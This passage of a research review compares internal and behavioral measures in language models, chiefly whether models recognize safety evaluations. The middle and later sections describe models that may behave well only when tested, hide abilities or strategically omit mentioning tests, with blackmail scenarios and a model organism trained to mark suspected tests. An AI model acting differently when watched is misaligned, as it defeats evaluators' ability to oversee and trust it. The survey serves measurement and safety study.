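Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, are more skeptical that failed answers conceal much knowledge. They tested five models on 791,060 obscure facts from Arabic Wikipedia, asking for each fact eight times in Arabic and eight in English. For 91 to 98% of the facts they labeled unknown, the models never gave a correct answer in eight attempts, and the researchers conclude that the knowledge is missing. That doesn't follow, because the probe in *Inside-Out* could pick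 out correct answers that 1,000 attempts had failed to produce. Applying the same ranking test to these facts, in several sizes of one model family, would help settle the matter.

In the same study, an internal and a behavioral measure moved in opposite directions between Gemma 4 12B and 31B. The share of facts the model knew rose from 6.5% to 12.9% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 17.0% in English. Aijaz and colleagues also trained a probe to predict, before the model answered, whether it knew the fact, and the probe's AUROC fell slightly, from 0.923 to 0.890. With 5,000 facts per model, this drop is too large to be sampling noise. But it doesn't mean that the larger model encodes fewer facts, because the probe measures how easily known facts can be separated from unknown ones, and each model has its own set of known facts. The 31B model's set includes more obscure facts, which may resemble the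 unknown ones more closely. Two models are also too few to establish a trend.

### Following a verdict from activations to answer

Villuri and colleagues traced where models lose a correct judgment, using the logic task on which Qwen3-0.6B answered YES all 1,200 times. They wrote out 30 proof structures of 8 to 16 steps for 20 topics each, which gave 600 valid conclusions, then made an invalid version of each conclusion with a single edit. Most edits reversed the meaning, for instance by adding "not", and others swapped two entities or two parts of the sentence. The prompt lists the premises and one candidate conclusion, and asks for one word, YES or NO.

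How the task is built determines the correct answer, so nobody has to grade the replies. The researchers trained each probe on 29 of the 30 proof structures and tested it on the other one, so that it couldn't succeed by memorizing a structure.

When the model must choose between YES and NO, its final activations determine the logit margin, and the sign of the margin determines the answer. The first step reduces thousands of numbers to one, and the second keeps only that number's sign. Neither step can add information, so the best possible prediction from the final activations is at least as good as the best from the margin, which is at least as good as the best from the answer. This ordering doesn't cover a linear probe that reads one token at a middle layer. Such a probe may miss information that later layers bring in from other tokens, which is one way that answers can be more accurate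 than probes, as they were on GSM8K.

If a model's answers are no better than chance, the AUROCs of the margin and the probe together indicate what went wrong:

| Regime | Margin | Probe | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | high | high | moving the cutoff between YES and NO |
| Concealed | near 0.5 | high | reading the activations |
| Absent | low | about equally low | nothing, as there is no verdict to recover |

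"Concealed" implies no intent here. It means that the model computes a verdict along a direction that its output step doesn't read.

| Qwen3 | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe (AUROC) | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Margin (AUROC) | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Free-form answers (accuracy) | 0.500 | 0.932 | 0.848 |
| Forced choice (accuracy) | 0.500 | 0.923 | 0.943 |
| Margin with a fitted cutoff (accuracy) | 0.810 | 0.927 | 0.942 |

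The smallest model is mainly miscalibrated. Its average margin is 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so it would answer NO only to a conclusion that scored more than 4.6 standard deviations below average, and none did. Villuri and colleagues fitted a new cutoff on 29 structures and applied it to the thirtieth. This cutoff, a margin of about 2.93, corrects the miscalibration and raises accuracy to 81%.

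A rough calculation shows why the repair stops there. The mean margins of valid and invalid conclusions are 1.72 standard deviations apart. If both groups are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the best cutoff is halfway between the means, 0.86 standard deviations from each. That cutoff classifies Φ(0.86) ≈ 81% of conclusions correctly, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Higher accuracy would require margins that separate the two groups better.

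This also helps explain the effect of scale. Forced-choice accuracy rises by 42 points from 0.6B to 4B, but moving the smaller model's cutoff would raise its accuracy by 31 points, so only about 11 points depend on better margins. The concealed part, the probe's lead over the margin, shrinks from 0.076 to 0.010 and then to 0.008 at 8B, still slightly above zero. A probe also gave the right verdict on 63.4% of the 82 questions that the 4B model got wrong.

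The probe's score stops rising at 4B. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports a similar plateau in the Pythia models. A probe for associations given in the prompt scored near chance at 160M and 410M parameters, and 0.65 to 0.71 at 1B and above.

The 8B model's free-form accuracy is lower because 113 of its replies contained no YES or NO. Of its other replies, 93.7% were correct. Its verdicts were as good as the 4B model's, but it followed the answer format less reliably. The cutoff is well placed at that size and does not explain the lower accuracy.

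### How far the threshold explanation goes

To test whether the offset drives accuracy more generally, Villuri and colleagues varied the wording, the answer words and the order of the options in five models from three families. Across 90 such combinations, accuracy fell as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. The margin's AUROC changed much less than accuracy did. Adding four worked examples to the prompt reduced the 0.6B model's offset from 4.64 standard deviations to 0.01 and raised its accuracy to 81.9%, almost exactly the same as with the fitted cutoff.

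Chat training probably didn't cause the offset, because the 0.6B base model already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations. The 4B base model had almost none.

The explanation fails when the answers are arbitrary symbols. When "B" stood for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 in one option order. The margin ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards, which changing the cutoff cannot fix.

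The researchers also tested the method on a task where they expected to find little. An ant makes several moves on a grid, and the model has to judge whether a proposed final position is correct. Each wrong position is the true endpoint of another ant's path, so the position alone doesn't reveal whether it is correct. For paths of four to six moves, the 0.6B model's margin scored 0.538 and its probe 0.581, close to the "absent" pattern. For two or three moves, the scores were 0.587 and 0.704, so the model had computed part of the answer, and a larger share of what it encoded did not show in its margin.

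In the logic task, some of the probe's success comes from how plausible the conclusion sounds. A probe given only the conclusion scored 0.817, compared with 0.962 when the premises were included. The premises made a much larger difference when the invalid conclusion used the same words with their roles swapped (0.592 without them, 0.915 with them), so the model does encode, to some extent, whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Both tasks are synthetic, and no model was larger than 8 billion parameters.

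A misplaced cutoff can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*. K compares the scores of answers to the same question, so adding a constant to all of them doesn't change K. Cues in the wording of the answers are a more serious worry there, because the probe, unlike the three external scores, was trained on labeled answers.

Such cues can be strong. Villuri and colleagues also ran the more common kind of experiment, in which the model writes its own conclusion and a probe predicts whether it is correct. As a control, they trained a classifier on ten visible features of the text's length, format and completeness. With correctness labels based on keyword overlap, this classifier scored 0.870 on new structures and the probe 0.856. With stricter labels from two strong language models, the classifier scored 0.947 and the 4B model's probe 0.818.

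The explanation is that these models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which anyone can spot without looking at activations. The activations may still have held more information than the text, but a high probe score in open generation is weak evidence of hidden knowledge unless the probe beats a classifier that sees only the text. The short names in *Inside-Out* contain fewer visible signs of failure than an unfinished proof does.

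### A real reversal: predicting how people read

People tend to read predictable words faster. Psycholinguists measure unpredictability as surprisal, −log₂ p(word | context), so a word with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. To score a language model, they predict reading times from the length and frequency of each word, then add the model's surprisal and measure how much the prediction improves. Several studies found that larger models do worse on this test, and some researchers took this to mean that they process language less like people than smaller models do.

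*Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on 21 models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, with 14 million to 66 billion parameters, and calculated surprisal at every layer. It mainly uses the logit lens, which multiplies an inner layer's activations by the unembedding matrix as if that layer were the last. Surprisal at the last layer is a behavioral measure because it comes from the model's output probabilities, while surprisal at an inner layer is an internal measure.

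Inner layers usually fit reading times better than the last layers do. For the Dundee Corpus, a set of eye-tracking records, the improvement in log-likelihood (multiplied by 1,000) averaged 17.75 in the second fifth of the layers and 10.44 in the last fifth. For self-paced reading of the Natural Stories Corpus, where readers press a button to see each word, the figures were 23.75 and 7.11.

The effect of size also depended on the layer. At the last layer, the correlation between size and fit was mixed across the human data as a whole and tended to be negative for reading times. At each model's best layer, it was significantly positive on average. The reversal was clearest in five sets of reading times, where the behavioral measure worsened with scale while the internal one improved across the same models.

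Picking the best layer could favor large models because they have more layers to choose from. Kuribayashi and colleagues partly address this concern. For these reading times, typically around 80% of the inner layers in models with at least a billion parameters beat the best last-layer score in the same family, so the result doesn't depend on a few layers that scored well by chance.

There are exceptions. In the MAZE task, people choose the plausible next word from two options. For the Natural Stories version, larger models fit the data worse even at their best layer. In a test of multilingual models, the trend was still negative for several of the 13 languages.

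The reversal makes sense because the last layer is trained to predict the next token as accurately as possible, and a large model can do this better than a person. It can use far more of the preceding text than human working memory allows. Surprisal from early layers resembles that of a bigram model, which uses only the previous word. This resemblance fades steadily with depth, and surprisal gets closer to that of OPT-66B, the most accurate predictor among the models tested.

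Large models are also unusually good at predicting rare words. If a model gives an obscure surname a probability of 1/2, the name's surprisal is only 1 bit, even though it may slow a human reader. In the Dundee Corpus, switching from the last layer to the best inner layer reduced errors most on long and infrequent words. A larger model's outputs thus look less human partly because it assigns high probabilities to words that people don't expect.

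## Do larger models recognize tests more often, and do they say so?

Safety evaluators test a model to learn how it will behave in ordinary use. A model that can tell tests from ordinary use might behave well only during tests, or hide a dangerous ability until they are over. Even a model that isn't trying to deceive evaluators may act differently in a scenario that looks staged. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld its full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the model often mentioned being tested and probably also recognized tests without mentioning them.

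Larger open models don't consistently recognize tests more often or mention being tested more often. The clearest opposite trends are between two behavioral measures in successive versions of Claude. Opus 4.6 mentions being tested less often than Opus 4.5 but recognizes tests better when asked.

To measure whether a model recognizes tests, researchers examine its activations, ask it directly whether a prompt is a test, or count how often it mentions being tested without being asked. A direct question measures the ability to recognize tests, while unprompted mentions also depend on the model's tendency to bring the subject up, so a model can get better at recognizing tests while mentioning them less. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, analyzes the ability and the tendency separately.

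### A reported power law

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, studied models from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They started from 203 prompts that contrast testing with deployment, such as a multiple-choice question asking the model whether it knows it is undergoing an evaluation. At every layer, they computed the difference-of-means direction between the two kinds of prompt and scaled it to length 1. They then ran 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half of them tests, and scored each prompt by its average projection onto this direction. For each model, they kept the best layer and plotted

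s = |AUROC − 0.5|

against size. Because of the absolute value, a direction that ranks every test below every ordinary prompt gets the same score as one that ranks them all above.

Chaudhary and colleagues report that s follows a power law, s = aN^b, where N is the parameter count, and propose using it to forecast the awareness of larger models. They don't state the exponent b. The law must fail at some size, because s can't exceed 0.5. For example, if s were 0.2 at 1 billion parameters and grew as N^0.15, it would reach 0.5 at about 450 billion parameters.

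The evidence within model families is limited. The paper counts 15 models but names only ten in the four families it analyzes: five Gemma 3 models, two Llama 3.1, two Phi-3 and one GPT-OSS. (The other five may be Qwen 2.5 models.) Gemma 3 is the only one of the four with more than two sizes, and its largest model doesn't follow the family's trend. The wording around the prompts also affects scores, since GPT-OSS-20B scored substantially higher with its default chat template than with two alternatives.

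Chaudhary and colleagues left Qwen out of the main analysis because its layer patterns looked anomalous. They linked this to reports that Qwen had been trained on some benchmarks. Qwen's scores in their appendix do not rise with size, so excluding it makes the trend look more general than it is. They also did not measure behavior, so their data can't show whether larger models act on this information or mention it.

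### Asking the models as well

Manek used the same contrastive prompts and test items, but tested more sizes of Qwen 2.5 and also asked each model for a one-word verdict on every item. In this table of the full results, depth is the position of the best layer, from 0 at the start of the model to 1 at the end.

| Model | Best AUROC | Depth | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 0.560 |
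| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 0.492 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 0.475 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 0.590 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 0.588 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 0.610 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 0.507 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 0.508 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 0.515 |

In Gemma 2, both measures fall with size, which contradicts the power law. In Qwen 2.5, the two models with the best internal scores, 1.5B and 3B, do no better than chance when asked. Llama 3.2 1B has the highest internal score of all and also answers at chance, but it gives a usable answer to only 60% of the items.

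A rank correlation summarizes the six Qwen models. With d as the difference between a model's two ranks and n as the number of models,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

From the smallest model to the largest, the internal scores rank 2, 5, 6, 1, 4, 3 and the behavioral scores rank 3, 2, 1, 5, 6, 4. The squared differences add up to 56, so the rank correlation between the two scores is ρ = 1 − 336/210 = −0.6. The correlation with size is −0.09 for the internal score and +0.6 for the behavioral score. The behavioral measure tends to rise with size and the internal one shows no trend, so the two do not trend in opposite directions. Six models are also too few to prove much. About 24% of random orderings would give a correlation of 0.6 or more in either direction, and significance at the 5% level would require about 0.89.

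A misplaced cutoff, like the one Villuri and colleagues found in a small Qwen3 model, could explain the poor answers of the 1.5B and 3B models. Manek scored only what the models wrote, so these results can't rule it out.

Another reason the internal scores of the 14B and 32B models are hard to interpret is that they peak within the first few layers, where an activation still mostly reflects an individual word. Manek suggests that larger models may represent the distinction more abstractly and make it available earlier, but the direction seems at least as likely to be picking up differences in vocabulary. In Noël's reanalysis, the choice of prompts determines whether the trend is positive or negative, which gives further reason for doubt.

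Manek tested the grounds for excluding Qwen. When given the first 60% of a question, no model in any family reproduced much of the rest, and the test items were less predictable to every model than comparable items. So there is little sign that Qwen memorized this dataset, though its training data may have included text about AI evaluations in general.

### Recognition without comment

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared models' activations with their unprompted mentions of being tested. They studied Qwen3 8B and 32B, Olmo 3 7B and 32B, Gemma 4 31B and Nemotron 49B. They derived a direction in the activations from 16 pairs of prompts that differ only in framing, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They then used this direction to separate prompts in the honesty benchmark MASK from real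 user messages in WildChat.

In every model, the best layer had an AUROC above 0.7, while random directions stayed near 0.5. The direction therefore carries information about the difference between the two sets of prompts, but the sets also differ in topic, style and length. The result can also depend heavily on the layer and on which tokens are used. In Nemotron, the direction at the last token works only in the earliest layers. When Heidari and colleagues averaged over all tokens instead, the AUROC in the middle layers was about 0.3, so the direction separated the prompts but ranked them backwards.

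The researchers measured stated awareness by sampling three outputs for each of 1,000 MASK prompts and having GPT-5.4 grade them from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model changes its answer because it believes it is being tested). At least 93.9% of each model's outputs scored 0. Most of the rest scored 1, for a weak or ambiguous hint, and at most 0.2% scored 2 or 3.

These rates depend on the grader's instructions. With a looser 0-to-100 scale, the same grader gave positive scores to 57 to 67% of outputs from the chat-trained Olmo models. Most of these outputs discussed a role or an instruction in the prompt. The researchers read 80 outputs that scored 0 on the strict scale and at least 75 on the loose one. Only four explicitly mentioned evaluation. This makes the strict scale's low rates more believable, though nobody checked the grader against human ratings.

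Prompt by prompt, the internal score barely predicted stated awareness. The rank correlation stayed below 0.19 at every layer of every model, and in four of the six models a random direction did at least as well. Some of this weakness was inevitable, because so few outputs mention a test. If a share p of outputs gets a positive score, and those scores are all equal, even a perfect predictor can only reach a rank correlation of

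ρ_max = √(3p(1 − p)).

The maximum correlation is about 0.41 for Olmo 3 32B, where p is 6.1%, and about 0.07 for Nemotron, where p is 0.17%. All 1,000 prompts were also tests, so the correlation only shows whether the internal score distinguishes the tests a model will remark on from those it won't.

Heidari and colleagues then added the direction to the activations of four models as the models generated text. Pushing the activations toward the evaluation side raised the average grade by up to about 1.5 points in Qwen3 8B, 0.7 in Olmo 3 7B and 0.2 in Olmo 3 32B. The results for Qwen3 32B were irregular, and many settings produced empty outputs. The direction can therefore influence what a model writes about being tested. But the researchers built it from prompts that name an evaluator, so adding it may introduce the idea of evaluation into a model that had not recognized a test.

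The same measurements on earlier versions of Olmo show how training changes these results. The "base" version has only learned to predict text. Developers then train it on example answers, next on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally on reasoning before it answers. This table gives the percentage of outputs with any sign of stated awareness:

| Olmo 3 | Base | Example answers | Answer pairs | Reasoning |
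|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 32B | 0.9 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 6.1 |

The internal measure was above chance in the base models, rose after training on example answers, and then stayed about the same. The direction also changed little after that point. Its cosine similarity between any two later stages was at least 0.998, compared with 0.72 (7B) and 0.83 (32B) between the base model and the later stages. Both measures therefore rise early in chat training, with no reversal. The effect of steering grew with each stage in the 7B model, but in the 32B model it was strongest in the base version, then weakened, and partly recovered with reasoning.

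Stated test awareness also shows no clear trend with model size here. After reasoning training, hints about being tested appear about twice as often in the 32B Olmo model's outputs as in the 7B model's, but the rates for the two Qwen3 models differ by less than 0.2 points.

### Successive versions of Claude

For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) includes results from the UK AI Security Institute, which tested an early version over three working days. The institute simulated work inside an AI company to see whether the model would sabotage safety research, and found no sabotage. It also measured test recognition in three ways:

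| Percentage | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions being tested, unprompted | 11.4 | 11.0 | 2.3 |
| Picks the test out of two conversations | 62 | 72 | 80 |
| Recognizes a single conversation as a test | 15 | 12.5 | 45.5 |

From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, stated awareness of being tested falls by almost nine points, while recognition of tests when asked rises. The trends are opposite, but both measures are behavioral. The comparison is also across model generations, and Anthropic doesn't publish parameter counts for these models.

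The jump from 12.5% to 45.5% probably exaggerates the improvement. The score for recognizing a single conversation depends on how readily the model answers "test", and the institute's summary gives no false-positive rate (the share of real conversations the model called tests). Choosing between two conversations avoids this problem, and the score works like an AUROC, so the model's ability to separate tests from real conversations rose from about 0.72 to 0.80.

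If the scores behind the model's answers are normally distributed with equal spread, tests and real conversations are 0.82 standard deviations apart for Opus 4.5 and 1.19 for Opus 4.6. With the cutoff for answering "test" unchanged, this better separation would raise recognition of single conversations from 12.5% to only about 22%. The rest of the increase would come from a lower cutoff.

Anthropic also looked for awareness in Opus 4.6's activations, using a blackmail scenario that it considers one of its less realistic tests. It trained a copy of the model, called an activation oracle, to describe activations in words, then applied it to 50 randomly chosen tokens in each transcript. If any of the 50 descriptions suggested awareness of a test, Anthropic counted the model as aware in that transcript. The measured rate of awareness was very high, even among transcripts that never mentioned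 a test. But requiring only one description out of 50 makes false positives likely. If the oracle wrongly mentioned testing for 2% of tokens, and its errors were independent, it would flag 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64% of transcripts even if the model was never aware.

There is better evidence that these internal representations affect behavior. When Anthropic subtracted a direction that contrasts being tested with having a conversation, the model mentioned tests less often. In automated audits it also misbehaved moderately more, mainly by helping with misuse and obeying harmful instructions from the operator. Other evaluation directions and random ones had much smaller effects. Anthropic warns that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognizes misuse, so removing the suspicion may not reproduce how it behaves in real use. In the blackmail scenario and two similar tests, misbehavior stayed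 near zero.

Opus 4.6 may mention tests less often without concealing anything. In his post *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects future versions to recognize tests better and mention them less, partly because they won't need to spell out obvious conclusions, such as that a scenario is staged. He also expects some of the omissions to be strategic.

The fall in stated awareness did not continue across later Claude models. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of online notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model made about 30% more comments about being tested than Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's audits, largely because it refused more often and worded its refusals differently. In June 2026, Anthropic reported significantly more stated awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models, along with internal representations that could largely distinguish tests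 from real use. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described stated awareness as in line with previous models. These models differ in product line as well as release date, so they don't form a clean series.

There is no comparable series of internal measurements. The notes on Mythos Preview report signs of private suspicion of being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioral tests, but that used a different method and different scenarios from the blackmail analysis of Opus 4.6. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic searched mostly for problems in transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, so the findings give examples but no general rate. In one example, the model supports a dependent user over many simulated months. Nothing in the conversation mentions grading, but the output of a tool that translates activations into text described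 it as "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In other transcripts, the tool's output indicated that the model thought it was being tested on whether it would refuse a request, and the model complied anyway.

One comparison of internal activations suggests that evaluation awareness doesn't rise steadily from one model generation to the next. During the later training of Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic saw a large increase in internal features related to evaluation awareness on alignment tests. The same analysis of Opus 4.6 found no similarly concerning pattern. But the analysis measured changes during training, so Opus 4.6 could still have had a high level of awareness throughout.

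### Can internal tools detect unstated awareness?

When models say less often that they are being tested, either they recognize fewer tests or they mention fewer of those they recognize. Researchers could use activations to tell which, but only if they can check their tools against cases where they know the model recognized a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a model to supply such cases.

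Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of AI models that add a section sign (§) to their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training taught the model to keep the sign but stop discussing tests in its reasoning. How often the model added the sign depended strongly on what it was told about its situation. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the sign appeared in 5.0% of answers when the prompt identified the model as one of the fictional family, and in 94.3% when the prompt also said that this was an evaluation. Telling the model that it was not being evaluated brought the rate below 1% on every benchmark in that comparison.

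Without such a hint, the sign mostly tracks whether the prompt looks like an exam question. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but only 14.8% of answers to WildChat messages. Across prompts, it correlated with the original model's remarks that something looked like a test question (Kendall rank correlation of 0.42), but not with its remarks that someone might be testing its intentions (−0.09). Safety evaluators care more about the second kind of suspicion.

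Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared. They used ten linear probes, 22 versions of a method that translates activations into likely words, and activation oracles. At the most informative position, just before the model starts to reason, the best version of each method had a median AUROC across four benchmarks of 0.661 for the probes, 0.717 for the translation method and 0.632 for the oracles. All three were close to chance on one benchmark. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers picked the best of many versions after seeing the results.

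One of the weaker probes used the same kind of direction as Heidari and colleagues, built from contrastive prompts that name a user or an evaluator. Its median AUROC was 0.485. Yet adding that direction to the activations raised the rate of the sign on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0.2%. In both studies, the direction could change the model's output but poorly predicted which prompts the unmodified model would treat or describe as tests. The low scores may partly come from the fine-tuning, since the researchers built every tool on the original model and applied it to the fine-tuned one.

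## Can the method of measurement decide the sign of the trend?

The method of measurement can decide the sign of the trend, at least for evaluation awareness. In August 2026, Noël applied one probing method 36 times to the same four Qwen2.5 models, changing only the wording of the prompts that define the probe. The score rose with model size for 21 wordings and fell for 15. The scoring method can also distort behavioral trends. In one comparison, grading answers by text matching lowered measured accuracy by 3 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and by 24 points for a 32-billion-parameter model of the same family, enough to make a real improvement look like a decline.

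### Thirty-six framings, one method

Chaudhary et al. and Manek each built their directions from a single set of contrasting prompts. Noël wrote six framings that announce a test and six that describe ordinary use, all surrounding the same task text. One test framing states that an oversight team is watching the session, and one ordinary framing describes a private chat that nobody records or grades. Noël paired each test framing with each ordinary one and computed a difference-of-means direction from each of the 36 pairs in every model. He scored each direction on the 400 items from the earlier studies, using the best layer's distance from chance, |AUROC − 0.5|.

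These three pairs share the oversight framing and differ only in the ordinary one:

| Ordinary framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Model answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

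Over all 36 pairs, the correlation runs from −0.988 to +0.939. The correlations from the two earlier studies have opposite signs, and both fall inside this range.

A correlation over four models is weak evidence of a trend. If the scores were independent, normally distributed noise, every value between −1 and 1 would be equally likely, and only values beyond ±0.95 would be significant at the 5% level. Two of the 36 correlations are that extreme, about as many as chance would produce. So few of these framings would establish a trend in Qwen2.5 by itself.

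A given pair of framings produces much the same slope on new test items, though, so the slopes aren't just noise from the choice of items. Noël split the items in half at random 20 times and computed every framing pair's slope on each half. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.776, or 0.874 after a standard correction for using half the items. The slopes might still differ on four other models of the same sizes.

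The sign also varied in two other families, with models of up to 32 billion parameters. Across six Qwen3 models, the correlation ranged from −0.622 to +0.999, and 67% of the pairs gave a positive trend. Across four OLMo-2 models, it ranged from −0.843 to +0.995, and 83% of the pairs gave a positive trend, so a researcher who picked one pair at random would still find a negative trend one time in six. OLMo-2 may have a real upward tendency, but the 36 pairs share framings and models, so they aren't independent evidence of one.

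The directions also differ between pairs of framings. Two directions from the same pair, built on separate halves of the items, have a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs have an average cosine similarity of 0.37, which corresponds to an angle of about 68 degrees.

### How much of the score belongs to the model?

To find out, Noël used generalizability theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists developed for exams and ratings. It treats each score as a sum of parts. One part depends only on the model, one only on the framing, and one only on the sample of test items. The remaining parts depend on particular combinations of these. The analysis estimates how much each part varies.

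A framing can reverse the order of two models if it affects their scores differently, for example by adding 0.05 to the 3B model's score and subtracting 0.05 from the 7B model's. This difference in effect is an interaction between model and framing. A framing that adds 0.03 to every model's score doesn't change the differences between them.

With k framings and n samples of items, the reliability of a comparison between models is

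Eρ² = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mf/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_res/(kn))

Here σ²_m is the variance between models, σ²_mf the model-by-framing interaction, σ²_mi the model-by-item interaction, and σ²_res whatever is left. The result is the share of the variation in models' average scores that reflects lasting differences between them, and 0.80 is a conventional minimum. Suppose the four components are 4, 12, 2 and 6:

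| Framings (k) | Item samples (n) | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4/24 = 0.17 |
| 1 | 100 | 4/16.08 = 0.25 |
| 12 | 1 | 4/7.5 = 0.53 |
| 12 | 10 | 4/5.25 = 0.76 |

Using a hundred times as many items helps much less than using twelve times as many framings, because extra items don't average out the interaction between model and framing.

The real numbers for Qwen2.5 are worse. Differences between models account for 0.8% of the variance in the scores, and the reliability with one framing and one item sample is 0.018. Adding items without limit would raise the reliability only to 0.021, while adding framings without limit, with the study's four item samples, would raise it to 0.541. Differences between models account for more of the variance in Qwen3 (3.2%) and OLMo-2 (13.1%), but in every family the interaction between model and framing accounts for a larger share than they do.

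The share may be only 0.8% because the four models hardly differ, not because the instrument is bad. Even a perfect thermometer would look unreliable if you used it on four people with the same temperature. But if the models hardly differ, the published differences between them are spurious. The published scores span 0.102, while the models' averages over all 36 pairs of framings span only 0.023. Whether the instrument is bad or the models hardly differ, a single pair of framings can't rank them.

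Noël estimates that about nine framings would be enough if the models really differ as much as the published scores suggest, and the OLMo-2 data give ten. A stricter analysis, which treats the test framings and the ordinary ones as separate choices, gives 56 test framings.

All these figures are imprecise because four models give a poor estimate of how much models vary. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied the same theory to behavioral safety scores from five models, four benchmarks and four scaffolds (the software that surrounds a model). It estimated reliability at 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879.

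Processing choices that papers rarely report also mattered. Noël wrote 12 versions of the analysis, all consistent with the published descriptions. They differed in which layers and tokens they included, whether they cut long prompts, and how the prompt file marked line endings. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component.

### Directions with no content

A second problem, which no choice of framing can fix, is that the two halves of the test items differ in format. The "test" half consists of artificial multiple-choice questions, and the "ordinary use" half consists of real requests from users. Noël trained a classifier only on which words each item contains, and it reached an AUROC of 0.993 on held-out items. Words such as "choice" and "choices" indicated a test, while "write" and "message" indicated ordinary use. Any direction that responds to format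 will therefore score well, even if it has nothing to do with being tested.

Noël used Manek's contrastive prompts to test how well a meaningless direction would score. Manek's direction is an average of differences between paired prompts. Noël randomly flipped the signs of these differences before averaging, so the result no longer points consistently from ordinary use to testing. These content-free directions reached 70 to 116% of the published scores. Across four models and two prompt formats, only three of the eight published scores exceeded the content-free average by two standard deviations, and no model's scores did so under both formats.

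A meaningless direction can score this well for two reasons. Prompts in the two halves look so different that their activations differ along many directions. The score also takes the best layer and ignores the sign, so chance alone raises it.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested for the format problem in Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained to separate benchmark questions from chat messages classified 94.5% of ordinary requests as tests after another model had rewritten them as benchmark questions. It classified none of the conversational test items as tests. When the training data included both formats in both classes, the probe classified 7.2% of the rewritten requests and 100% of the conversational test items as tests.

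This repair may be less complete than it looks. The conversational "tests" were opening lines from a dialogue dataset, and little in such a line shows that anyone is testing the model. The repaired probe may have learned to recognize the datasets.

### What survives of the two scaling claims

The upward trend that Chaudhary and colleagues found remains after the one correction Noël could apply. Picking the best of many layers inflates every score, and subtracting an estimate of this inflation lowers the correlation with size from +0.600 to +0.561. This is a weak test, but Noël couldn't do the stronger ones, which try other framings or content-free directions, because they would have required running the 15 models, some with as many as 70 billion parameters.

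They left out Qwen because its small models scored unusually high, which they took as a sign of contamination. That reason looks weaker. In Noël's data, the small Qwen2.5 models outscore the large ones under only 18 of the 36 pairs. Contamination should appear under any framing, so we can't tell from the pattern alone what caused it.

Manek's claim that the best layer moves with scale has weaker support. The scores of neighboring layers are so similar that resampling the items typically moves the best layer across 26% of the model's depth, and in one case across 83%. The published score for Qwen2.5 7B is also below the content-free average under both prompt formats.

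Two score files released with one of the two studies appear to have their rows and columns swapped, and the sign of the published trend depends on which orientation is right. This is unresolved. Noël asked the researchers about it and takes no position.

Noël's main analysis covers only four models from one family, none larger than 7 billion parameters. One researcher wrote all the framings, and a narrower set would have produced a narrower range of trends. The results concern a method of measurement and leave open whether models represent that they are being tested. The check with content-free directions gave similar results for refusal of harmful requests, but nobody has run the full 36-pair design on truth directions.

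### Wider activations

Some artifacts depend on size itself. Larger models usually have wider activations, i.e. more numbers per vector, and a linear probe has one weight for each. Take N prompts with activations of width d, and label each prompt true or false. There are 2^N possible labelings. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) derives how many of them a linear probe can separate without error, a result that Thomas Cover published in 1965:

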